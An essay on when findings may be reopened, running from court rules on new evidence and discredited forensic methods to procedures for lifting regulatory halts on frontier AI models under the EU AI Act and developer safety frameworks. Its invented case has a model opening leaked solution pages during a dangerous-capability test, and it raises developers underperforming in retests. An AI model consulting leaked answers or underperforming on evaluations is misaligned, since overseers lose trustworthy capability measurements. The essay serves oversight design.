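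In a land dispute before the Court of Appeal of Jamaica, a party asked the court to admit satellite images taken between 1991 and 2003, with an analyst's opinion that they showed no building on the site before 1999. The court applied the conditions from *Ladd v Marshall*. Even if the analysis was important and credible, the first condition required the party to explain why nobody could have bought the images and hired the analyst before the trial.

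Courts have good reason for this reluctance, because a losing party can nearly always find another expert who reads the evidence differently. If each new opinion counted as new evidence, no judgment that relied on experts would ever be final, and rich parties could reopen cases more often than poor ones. The NRC took a similar position in 2010 in a case about the Prairie Island reactors in Minnesota. A licensing board had allowed a late objection because official documents had only recently brought the relevant information together. The Commission reversed the board because it held that the objector should have assembled the information itself when the pieces first became available.

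Courts are more willing to accept a new laboratory test on an old object. Police investigating the murder of Stephen Lawrence in London seized a jacket from Gary Dobson in 1993, and a court acquitted him in 1996. A later examination found a tiny bloodstain on the jacket that matched Lawrence. By then, English law allowed a second trial for very serious crimes if there was new and compelling evidence, and it counted evidence as new if nobody had presented it at the first trial. In 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed the acquittal, and a jury convicted Dobson the following year. US federal law allows some prisoners to have old samples tested for DNA, and to ask for a new trial even after the usual deadline if the results are strong enough.

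A laboratory test produces a new fact, such as whose blood is on a jacket, while a second opinion may produce only a disagreement. This distinction doesn't settle every case, because an arithmetic error discovered in an old calculation is not a new physical fact, yet it may be easier to verify than the source of a bloodstain.

US endangered species rules used to explicitly allow the government to remove a species from the protected list if later investigations showed that the original data, or the interpretation of those data, had been wrong (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003). This did not require finding new animals or plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species List Revisions* treats such errors separately from recoveries, in which the original listing was right and the species later did better.

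One listing that ended this way was for the cactus ferruginous pygmy-owl in Arizona. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Delisted Species*, the agency listed these owls in 1997 and removed them in 2006 because of an error in the original data, as the population was "not a listable entity". A federal appeals court had ruled in 2003 that the agency had not justified treating the Arizona owls as a population that qualified for separate protection. The agency listed the owl again in 2023, this time as a threatened subspecies across its whole range, so correcting the first finding did not mean the owl was safe.

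Under a later version of the rule, *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2024), the agency could remove a species that should never have been listed only if "new information" had become available since the listing. Whether a reanalysis of the old data met that condition depended on whether its result counted as information. In November 2025, the agency proposed deleting the phrase, so that it would only have to decide whether the species met the legal definition on the best data available (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2025). The deletion would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also make it easier for a new administration to reverse a listing it disliked by reading the same data differently.

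### Discredited forensic methods

Courts have faced the problem most sharply when scientists lose confidence in a method that helped convict someone. The evidence is the same, but experts no longer believe it proves what they once said it did.

In 1997 a California jury convicted William Richards of murdering his wife, partly because a dentist testified that a mark on her hand was consistent with Richards's unusual teeth. The dentist later withdrew this opinion. In 2012 the state's Supreme Court upheld the conviction by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that an expert's opinion does not become false evidence merely because the expert changed his mind. Two years later, the state legislature changed the definition of false evidence to include opinions that the expert has repudiated or that later research has undermined. The same court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2016.

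A medical examiner told a Texas jury in 1999 that a small child had died of deliberate asphyxiation, and the jury convicted Neal Robbins of murder. She later reclassified the cause of death as undetermined. The state's highest criminal court refused to overturn the conviction in 2011. In 2013 Texas passed a law that allows prisoners to challenge a conviction with scientific evidence that was unavailable at the trial or that contradicts the science the prosecution relied on. They must show that the jury probably would not have convicted them if it had heard this evidence. The court ordered a new trial for Robbins in 2014.

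In both states, the courts changed their decisions after the legislature changed the rule, years after the experts had withdrawn their opinions. Saccharin's removal from the US list of carcinogens also followed a change in the criteria. The courts' first decisions were not unreasonable, since an expert's new opinion can also be wrong, and prisoners' supporters may pressure witnesses to recant. The laws partly address this by requiring the prisoner to show that the changed science matters to the verdict, so a conviction can stand if strong evidence from other sources remains.

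A faulty method may also have affected many cases at once, and courts will correct them slowly if they wait for each prisoner to apply. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its examiners had overstated what microscopic hair comparison could prove. Their testimony contained errors in 257 of the first 268 trials reviewed in which it had helped the prosecution. The US Justice Department agreed to notify defendants and not to object to missed deadlines when they challenged their convictions in federal court. But most of the convictions were in state courts, where prosecutors could insist on the deadlines.

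## Rules for reopening a finding about an AI model

Courts and licensing bodies developed their rules for reopening findings over many decades, but few such rules exist for AI. The closest one in force is Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". That status brings extra duties but does not require a halt.

### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

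Article 52 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*. One of the two main ways a model can acquire systemic-risk status is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if the model's training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate this. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model gets the status.

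The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The developer can later request a reassessment, under conditions that the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out in the official text:

- The developer must wait at least six months after the designation.
- The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision".
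- If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission must take the request into account, but it is not required to reassess the model and has no deadline for answering. As worded, the provision covers only models that the Commission designated itself, so a developer whose arguments failed at the notification stage has no equivalent right. Developers in either position could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months, but the court would review whether the decision was lawful and would not retest the model.

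Suppose a developer learns, after a designation, that the answers to an important test had been online all along. It is unclear whether this is a reason that has "arisen since" the decision. On a strict reading it isn't, because the answers were online before the decision and only the discovery is new. The wording supports this reading, because the question is whether the model can "still" be considered a systemic risk, which suggests that something about the model or the world must have changed. On a looser reading, a reason arises when somebody is first able to give it. The Commission's summary of the article uses the phrase "new evidence", which would include the discovery, but the summary is not legally binding.

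The International Court of Justice has nearly the opposite rule, since it accepts only facts that already existed at the time of the judgment. If test answers leaked before a decision and nobody noticed until afterwards, the leak would count as new under the Court's rule but perhaps not under the AI Act.

Even if the Commission accepted the discovery as new, it might keep the designation, because test results are only one of the criteria for designating a model. Others include the computing power used in training and the number of business users, which a leaked answer doesn't affect.

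It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated a model on its own initiative, let alone reassessed one. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should appear there.

A six-month wait is tolerable when a mistake causes only some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but it would be very long for a halt. Claude Fable 5 was back on the market after 18 days, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. Many developers would have replaced a halted model before they could ask for a review.

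### What developers' own rules provide

OpenAI and Anthropic describe in detail how they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but neither has published a procedure for withdrawing that decision. OpenAI may add one, since eWeek reported that the company was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, includes something close to a regular review. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is at least as safe as before, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The review is meant to catch growing dangers. If OpenAI discovered that it had overstated a model's abilities,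 this rule would not oblige it to correct the report, because the model would be unchanged and safer than the company had thought.

Under the same framework, OpenAI weighs the "methodological robustness" of its test results when it makes a finding, so a faulty test is clearly relevant to a review. But discrediting one test would not be enough to end a precautionary finding, because OpenAI can make such a finding without direct evidence of a crossing.

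Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) has a similar bias. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds and whether its past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable in light of new information. The policy requires no such review of decisions to hold a model back. A 2025 edition required a follow-up test whenever the company strengthened its safeguards, but the purpose was to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

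Anthropic has been more willing to correct its thresholds. In October 2024, it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, to a checkpoint that only triggers more tests, because it had concluded that the abilities it first described did not require the stronger safeguards. Revising the threshold is the right remedy when the threshold itself is wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant.

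A finding can be made much faster than anyone could withdraw it. In a share-sale filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the research threshold. Eight days later, it indicated in an updated filing that investors should regard the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo. The policy allows a finding based on expected progress. Such a finding is hard to refute until the forecast period has passed, and the policy doesn't specify how long that period is.

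Anthropic also commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with comparable models can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A delay that depends on Anthropic's lead would also end if a rival caught up, even if nobody had corrected the finding or reduced the danger.

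The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. An alert can lapse without anyone withdrawing a finding, so a false alert does less harm than a false finding.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Two of the weaknesses would also affect the withdrawal of a finding. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic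 now both promise to log changes to their frameworks, but not changes to individual findings.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. A written reopening procedure would have the same weakness, but it might have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

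Treaty proposals may avoid the problem by not relying on findings. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would mainly cap the computing power used in training and restrict some kinds of research. Under a plain cap, a developer gains nothing by showing that its model is weak, because the rule concerns how the model was made. That leaves fewer disputes about tests, and inspectors can count chips more easily than measure abilities. But a cap would also stop many harmless models, and without an exception like the one in Article 52, their developers would have no grounds to object.

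### Who may ask, and what counts as new

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, only the developer can request a reassessment. This limits requests, and the developer usually has the best evidence. But a developer with a newer model to sell may not bother to clear the old one, even if the same faulty test has produced findings against other companies. An outside researcher or a competitor may also be the one who discovers the fault. The Act's scientific panel can raise an alert that leads to a designation, but Article 52 gives it no power to start a reassessment.

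If anyone could formally request that a finding be reopened, the authority would probably get more requests than it could handle, particularly if rivals and activists used them to attack developers. As a compromise, the rules could give the developer a right to request reopening and require the authority to respond publicly when an outsider sends specific evidence of a testing fault. Outsiders also need a way to challenge the withdrawal of a finding, because a developer has little reason to ask the authority to reopen a decision that mistakenly cleared its own model, and the people a dangerous model might harm are not represented at the hearing.

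A rule could define "new" evidence as evidence of events after the finding, evidence discovered after the finding, or any evidence the authority did not consider when it made the finding. The first definition is the strictest and protects finality best, but it would exclude most testing faults, since a fault nearly always predates the finding that rests on it. The last is the loosest and would let a developer hold evidence back and use it later.

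Courts use a diligence test, which excludes late evidence that a party could have found in time. A similar rule for halt findings would give developers a strong reason to check the model's tests early. But a wrongful halt also harms users, who had no part in the developer's carelessness. It therefore seems better to admit the evidence and penalise the delay in another way, such as making a careless developer pay for the retest.

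The rule must also cover new analysis of old results. Courts have good reason to be wary of such analysis, but excluding all of it would leave some mistakes uncorrected, like the statistical fault that inflated METR's estimates. A workable rule would allow reanalysis when someone else can verify the error. Two statisticians with the same data can agree that a formula was wrong, but they might argue for years about whether a task was realistic.

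### The burden of proof

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that thresholds include a margin of safety and that developers and governments err on the side of safety when data are scarce. The same reasoning suggests that a developer should have to prove its model is below the threshold before a halt ends. The developer knows the model best and profits if the halt ends.

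This proof may be impossible to provide. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it had judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer that struggles to rule out a crossing to its own satisfaction will find it even harder to convince a sceptical authority. A heavy burden of proof could therefore make every halt permanent, even if the model never crossed the threshold.

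The burden of proof can be divided between the developer and the authority. The developer would first have to prove the fault, for instance that test answers had leaked and that the model had read them. The authority would then have to show, by a fixed date, that the remaining evidence and any retest still justified the halt. It would need to show only that the probability that the model was dangerous was above the cut-off it had set by weighing a wrongful halt against a wrongful resumption. For a precautionary finding, the developer should probably carry more of the burden, because the authority never claimed that the model had crossed the threshold.

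### Who runs the retest

The developer can start a retest soonest and knows how to get the best performance from its model, but it wants a low score. The original evaluator has the tasks and the experience but may want to defend its first result. An outsider has less reason to prefer either answer but is slower. METR's investigation of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, The Indian Express reported, and a halted developer would lose sales during a retest that long.

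Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports could serve as a template. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days. However, these reviewers comment on a report and do not run their own tests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

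One solution is for the outsider to control the tasks and scoring while the developer supplies engineers to run the model. The outsider should also be able to hire specialists to get the highest score they can from the model. This would cost more than a simple rerun, but it would be harder to present a half-hearted attempt as a negative result.

The halt must not stop all testing, because no one could then produce the evidence needed to lift it. Retests should be exempt, provided they take place on isolated machines.

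### Easing the halt in stages

An authority can relax some limits while it considers a request. It might allow the developer to use the model internally first, then approved organisations, and finally the public. Approved security teams could use the model to fix software while the dispute continued. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when it let selected organisations use Claude Mythos 5 before it released Fable 5 to everyone.

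Partial access reduces the harm from a wrongful halt, but it also exposes people to some of the danger before anyone has resolved the doubt. For a cyber capability, vetting users removes much of the risk. Vetting helps less if the main fear is that thieves will copy the model, because more users give thieves more ways to reach it. Partial access can also replace a decision, because once the important customers have their access back, neither the developer nor the authority has much reason to establish whether the finding was right.

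Each stage should therefore be reversible and have an end date. The developer can switch off access through its own servers, but it can't undo publishing the model for anyone to download, so publication should wait until the authority has withdrawn the finding.

### Repeat requests and publication

Limiting repeat requests saves the authority work and makes it harder for a developer to keep trying until it gets a lucky result. But a waiting period only delays that result. If each retest has an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, a developer that gets one retest every six months has a 47% chance of at least one miss within three years (1 − 0.9^6). Reviewers can address this by judging all the retests together, not only the latest one. They then don't need a fixed waiting period and can instead require each request to raise a ground they have not already considered.

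The authority should publish enough for outsiders to tell whether it reversed a finding because the finding was wrong or because it made a deal with the developer. The Commerce Department did not do this when it lifted its controls in June 2026. Publication also alerts other evaluators to a faulty test. But published tasks can end up in the next model's training data, publishing a working attack would help criminals, and developers have trade secrets to protect.

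Most of the useful information is harmless to publish, such as the nature of the fault, the other models that took the test, the retest scores, the evaluator's name and the reasons for the decision. The authority can withhold the tasks and attacks. Anthropic takes a sensible approach to such gaps in its policy on Risk Reports, disclosing that each redaction exists and trying to give a brief reason. Refused requests should be public too, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the procedure ever corrects anything.

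When an authority finds that a model has crossed a halt threshold, it could list that same day, before any dispute, the discoveries that would lead it to reconsider. OpenAI does something similar when it accepts the risk from a model. It records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

### Should a testing fault void the finding?

There is a good argument for voiding a finding as soon as someone proves the test behind it was faulty. A halt is a serious restriction, and whoever imposes it should have sound evidence. Evaluators would also check their tests more carefully if a flaw such as a leaked answer could void their findings.

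A fault in the test is not evidence that the model is below the threshold. If a proven fault ended the halt automatically, the public would bear the risk of the evaluator's mistake. A better rule is to downgrade the finding to a precautionary one. The authority would stop claiming that the model had crossed the threshold but would continue the halt for a short, fixed period while someone ran a retest.

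Voiding a finding is right when no evidence about the model remains, for example if the evaluator mixed up its files and reported another model's score. The model should then be treated as untested, so the developer may still be unable to release it until it passes the usual tests.

Nearly every large test has some faulty tasks, so a retest rule also needs a way to screen out faults that don't change the finding. Reviewers can remove the affected tasks and recalculate the score. If it stays well above the threshold, the halt can stay in place without a retest.

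### An invented case

Suppose a regulator halts any model that can complete at least half of a certain class of difficult cyberattacks. On 1 March, a model completes 13 of 20 test tasks (65%), and the regulator halts it. On 10 April, an engineer at the developer finds that solutions to nine of the tasks had been on a public website since November. According to the transcripts, the model completed eight of those nine tasks, and opened the page with the solution each time.

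The model passed five of the 11 tasks that had not leaked, or 45%. The fault matters because the score falls below the threshold without the leaked tasks. But 11 tasks are far too few to settle whether the model's true success rate is above the threshold, since five out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 72%.

The regulator needs fresh tasks. Assume that an outside evaluator can write 60 of them and run the retest on isolated machines in four weeks, and that the model passes 18 (30%). A model with a true success rate of 50% would do this badly only about once in 750 such tests. The evaluator also confirms that the model made a normal effort, and the regulator withdraws the finding. The length of the halt depends on the reopening rule:

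| Rule | What happens | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month bar, discovery counts as new | Request on 1 September, retest finished on 29 September | 212 days |
| Six-month bar, reasons must have arisen since the finding | The regulator refuses, because the solutions were online beforehand | No end by this route |
| Diligence test, developer had the transcripts from the start | The regulator refuses, because the developer could have found the leak in time | No end by this route |
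| Diligence test, regulator had kept the transcripts secret | Two weeks to decide on the request, retest finished on 22 May | 82 days |
| Immediate retest after a proven fault | Retest finished on 8 May | 68 days |
| Proven fault voids the finding | Halt ends on 10 April without a retest | 40 days |

The halt lasts 144 days longer under the six-month bar than with an immediate retest, and the regulator learns nothing more from the delay. The diligence test gives opposite results for the same model depending on who held the transcripts. It also gives the regulator an odd incentive to protect its finding by handing over the evidence early and hoping that nobody reads it closely.

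Voiding the finding looks best in the table only because the model turned out to be below the threshold, which nobody knew on 10 April. If the model had passed 40 of the 60 new tasks, voiding would have put a dangerous model back in use, while an immediate retest would have confirmed the halt. The extra four weeks are needed to find out whether the model is above the threshold.

### Limiting a reversal to the version tested

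The regulator in this example has cleared only one version of the model. Developers keep training models after the first release, and a few weeks of extra training on writing exploits could take this one from 30% to over 50%. OpenAI lists further training as a reason to reassess a model's risk. The decision should therefore identify the exact version, for example by a digital fingerprint of its files, along with the harness and computing budget used in the retest.

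For developers that update their products every few weeks, a full retest after each update would amount to another halt. Small updates could get a short comparison test, with a full retest after larger ones. Anthropic used a similar rule in 2024, when it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. A limit based on computing power alone would miss a small amount of training aimed directly at the dangerous skill, so any such training should also trigger a retest.

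Every other model that took the 20 tasks with internet access may have read the same solutions, so the regulator should recheck the findings on all of them without waiting for each developer to ask. Some of these models will probably still be over the threshold, and their halts should continue.
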